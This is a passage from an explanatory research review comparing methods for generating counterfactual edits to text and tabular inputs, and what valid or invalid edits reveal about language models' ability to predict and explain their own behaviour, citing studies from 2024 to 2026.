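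*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared the two approaches on text. One method used gradients to choose among plausible word replacements, and the other asked GPT-4 Turbo for an edit. On a BERT classifier that judged whether a sentence answers a question, the gradient search changed the label 99% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 42%. GPT-4 Turbo's edits were more fluent, with a median perplexity of 69 under GPT-2, compared with 102 for the search. On film reviews, the success rates were much closer, at 96% and 88%.

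A program can combine the two by having a language model write candidates and testing each one. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) did this with another BERT classifier. When a candidate failed, the writing model received feedback and tried again, and the search stopped at the first success. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, the success rate on news articles rose from 42% for a single attempt to 90% with written feedback. The average similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.53, so some of the gain came from larger edits.

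In these two studies the writer edits texts for a different model, so a failure is not evidence about self-knowledge, but the same loop would work if the writer and the target were the same model. The loop could also shrink an edit that is valid but too large. For example, if an edit raised a house's area from 3,000 to 10,000 square feet, repeated halving could find the smallest area that changes the answer, to within 500 square feet, in about four tests. This assumes that a larger area never lowers the model's estimate.

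Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a capable model to test edits to real chatbot prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A typical investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs $1 to $2.

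### What a failed edit shows

An invalid edit may look like proof that a model doesn't know its own behaviour, but there are other possible causes.

The request may be unclear. Mayne and colleagues' plain prompt didn't specify a small change, so proposing the largest house was a reasonable reply. Their other prompt did, and rewording each prompt 20 ways made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B's results on house prices. Kalyvas and colleagues' printed example for sentence pairs is more confusing. In it, the model has to decide whether a statement about a dog chasing a ball follows from "An animal is running outside". It doesn't, but the model answers yes. After changing "animal" to "cat", the model answers no. The edit counts as valid even though the first answer was wrong.

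A model may also lack a skill that the edit requires, such as the arithmetic in the jelly bean problem. Mayne and colleagues tested whether models could use the study's distance formula by asking which of four houses was closest to a given one. Models trained to reason at length were right at least 98% of the time, and the others were right 58% to 72% of the time. Since the reasoning models still failed at the main task, a missing skill can't be the whole explanation. Unstable answers can't be either, because 91% of Llama's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

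That leaves poor self-prediction as the most likely cause in this study. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer to a revised house. The model wrote about the threshold as if it belonged to some other system. Telling the model to propose several candidates and predict its own answer to each raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

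A valid edit is weak evidence of self-knowledge too. Anyone can turn a bad review into a good one without knowing which model will read it. A better test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, and the results are mixed:

- Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave other models an explanation of one answer and asked them to predict the explained model's answer to a similar case. Explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations did better than those from other models, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points.
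- Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Each model did no better at this than the other one did after training on the same data.
- Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on explanations of their original behaviour. They report that the models' explanations tracked their behaviour as it changed, which is hard to explain if the models had only memorised the training answers.

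### Newer and larger models

Sentiment edits were largely solved by 2024. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that edits written by models with 7 and 8 billion parameters changed the models' own sentiment labels at least 94% of the time, so high validity on film reviews is not a sign of recent progress.

There is less evidence of progress on minimal edits. When asked for the smallest edit on house prices, o3 reached a validity of 40%, about twice the next best score, but it had no such lead on the other two datasets. Released in April 2025, o3 was also among the newest models in the three main studies. The 2026 study by Kalyvas and colleagues used older models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear link among the commercial models between a model's size and how helpful its explanations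 were. Because the researchers chose the similar cases themselves, these results don't show whether the models can find a minimal edit.

Training on examples of good edits can help. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) found the word in each text that most affected a model's answer, had a model replace it, and trained on the results. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the validity of one-word edits rose from 30% to 60% on tweets and from 5% to 42% on news, but fell from 24% to 19% on sentence pairs.
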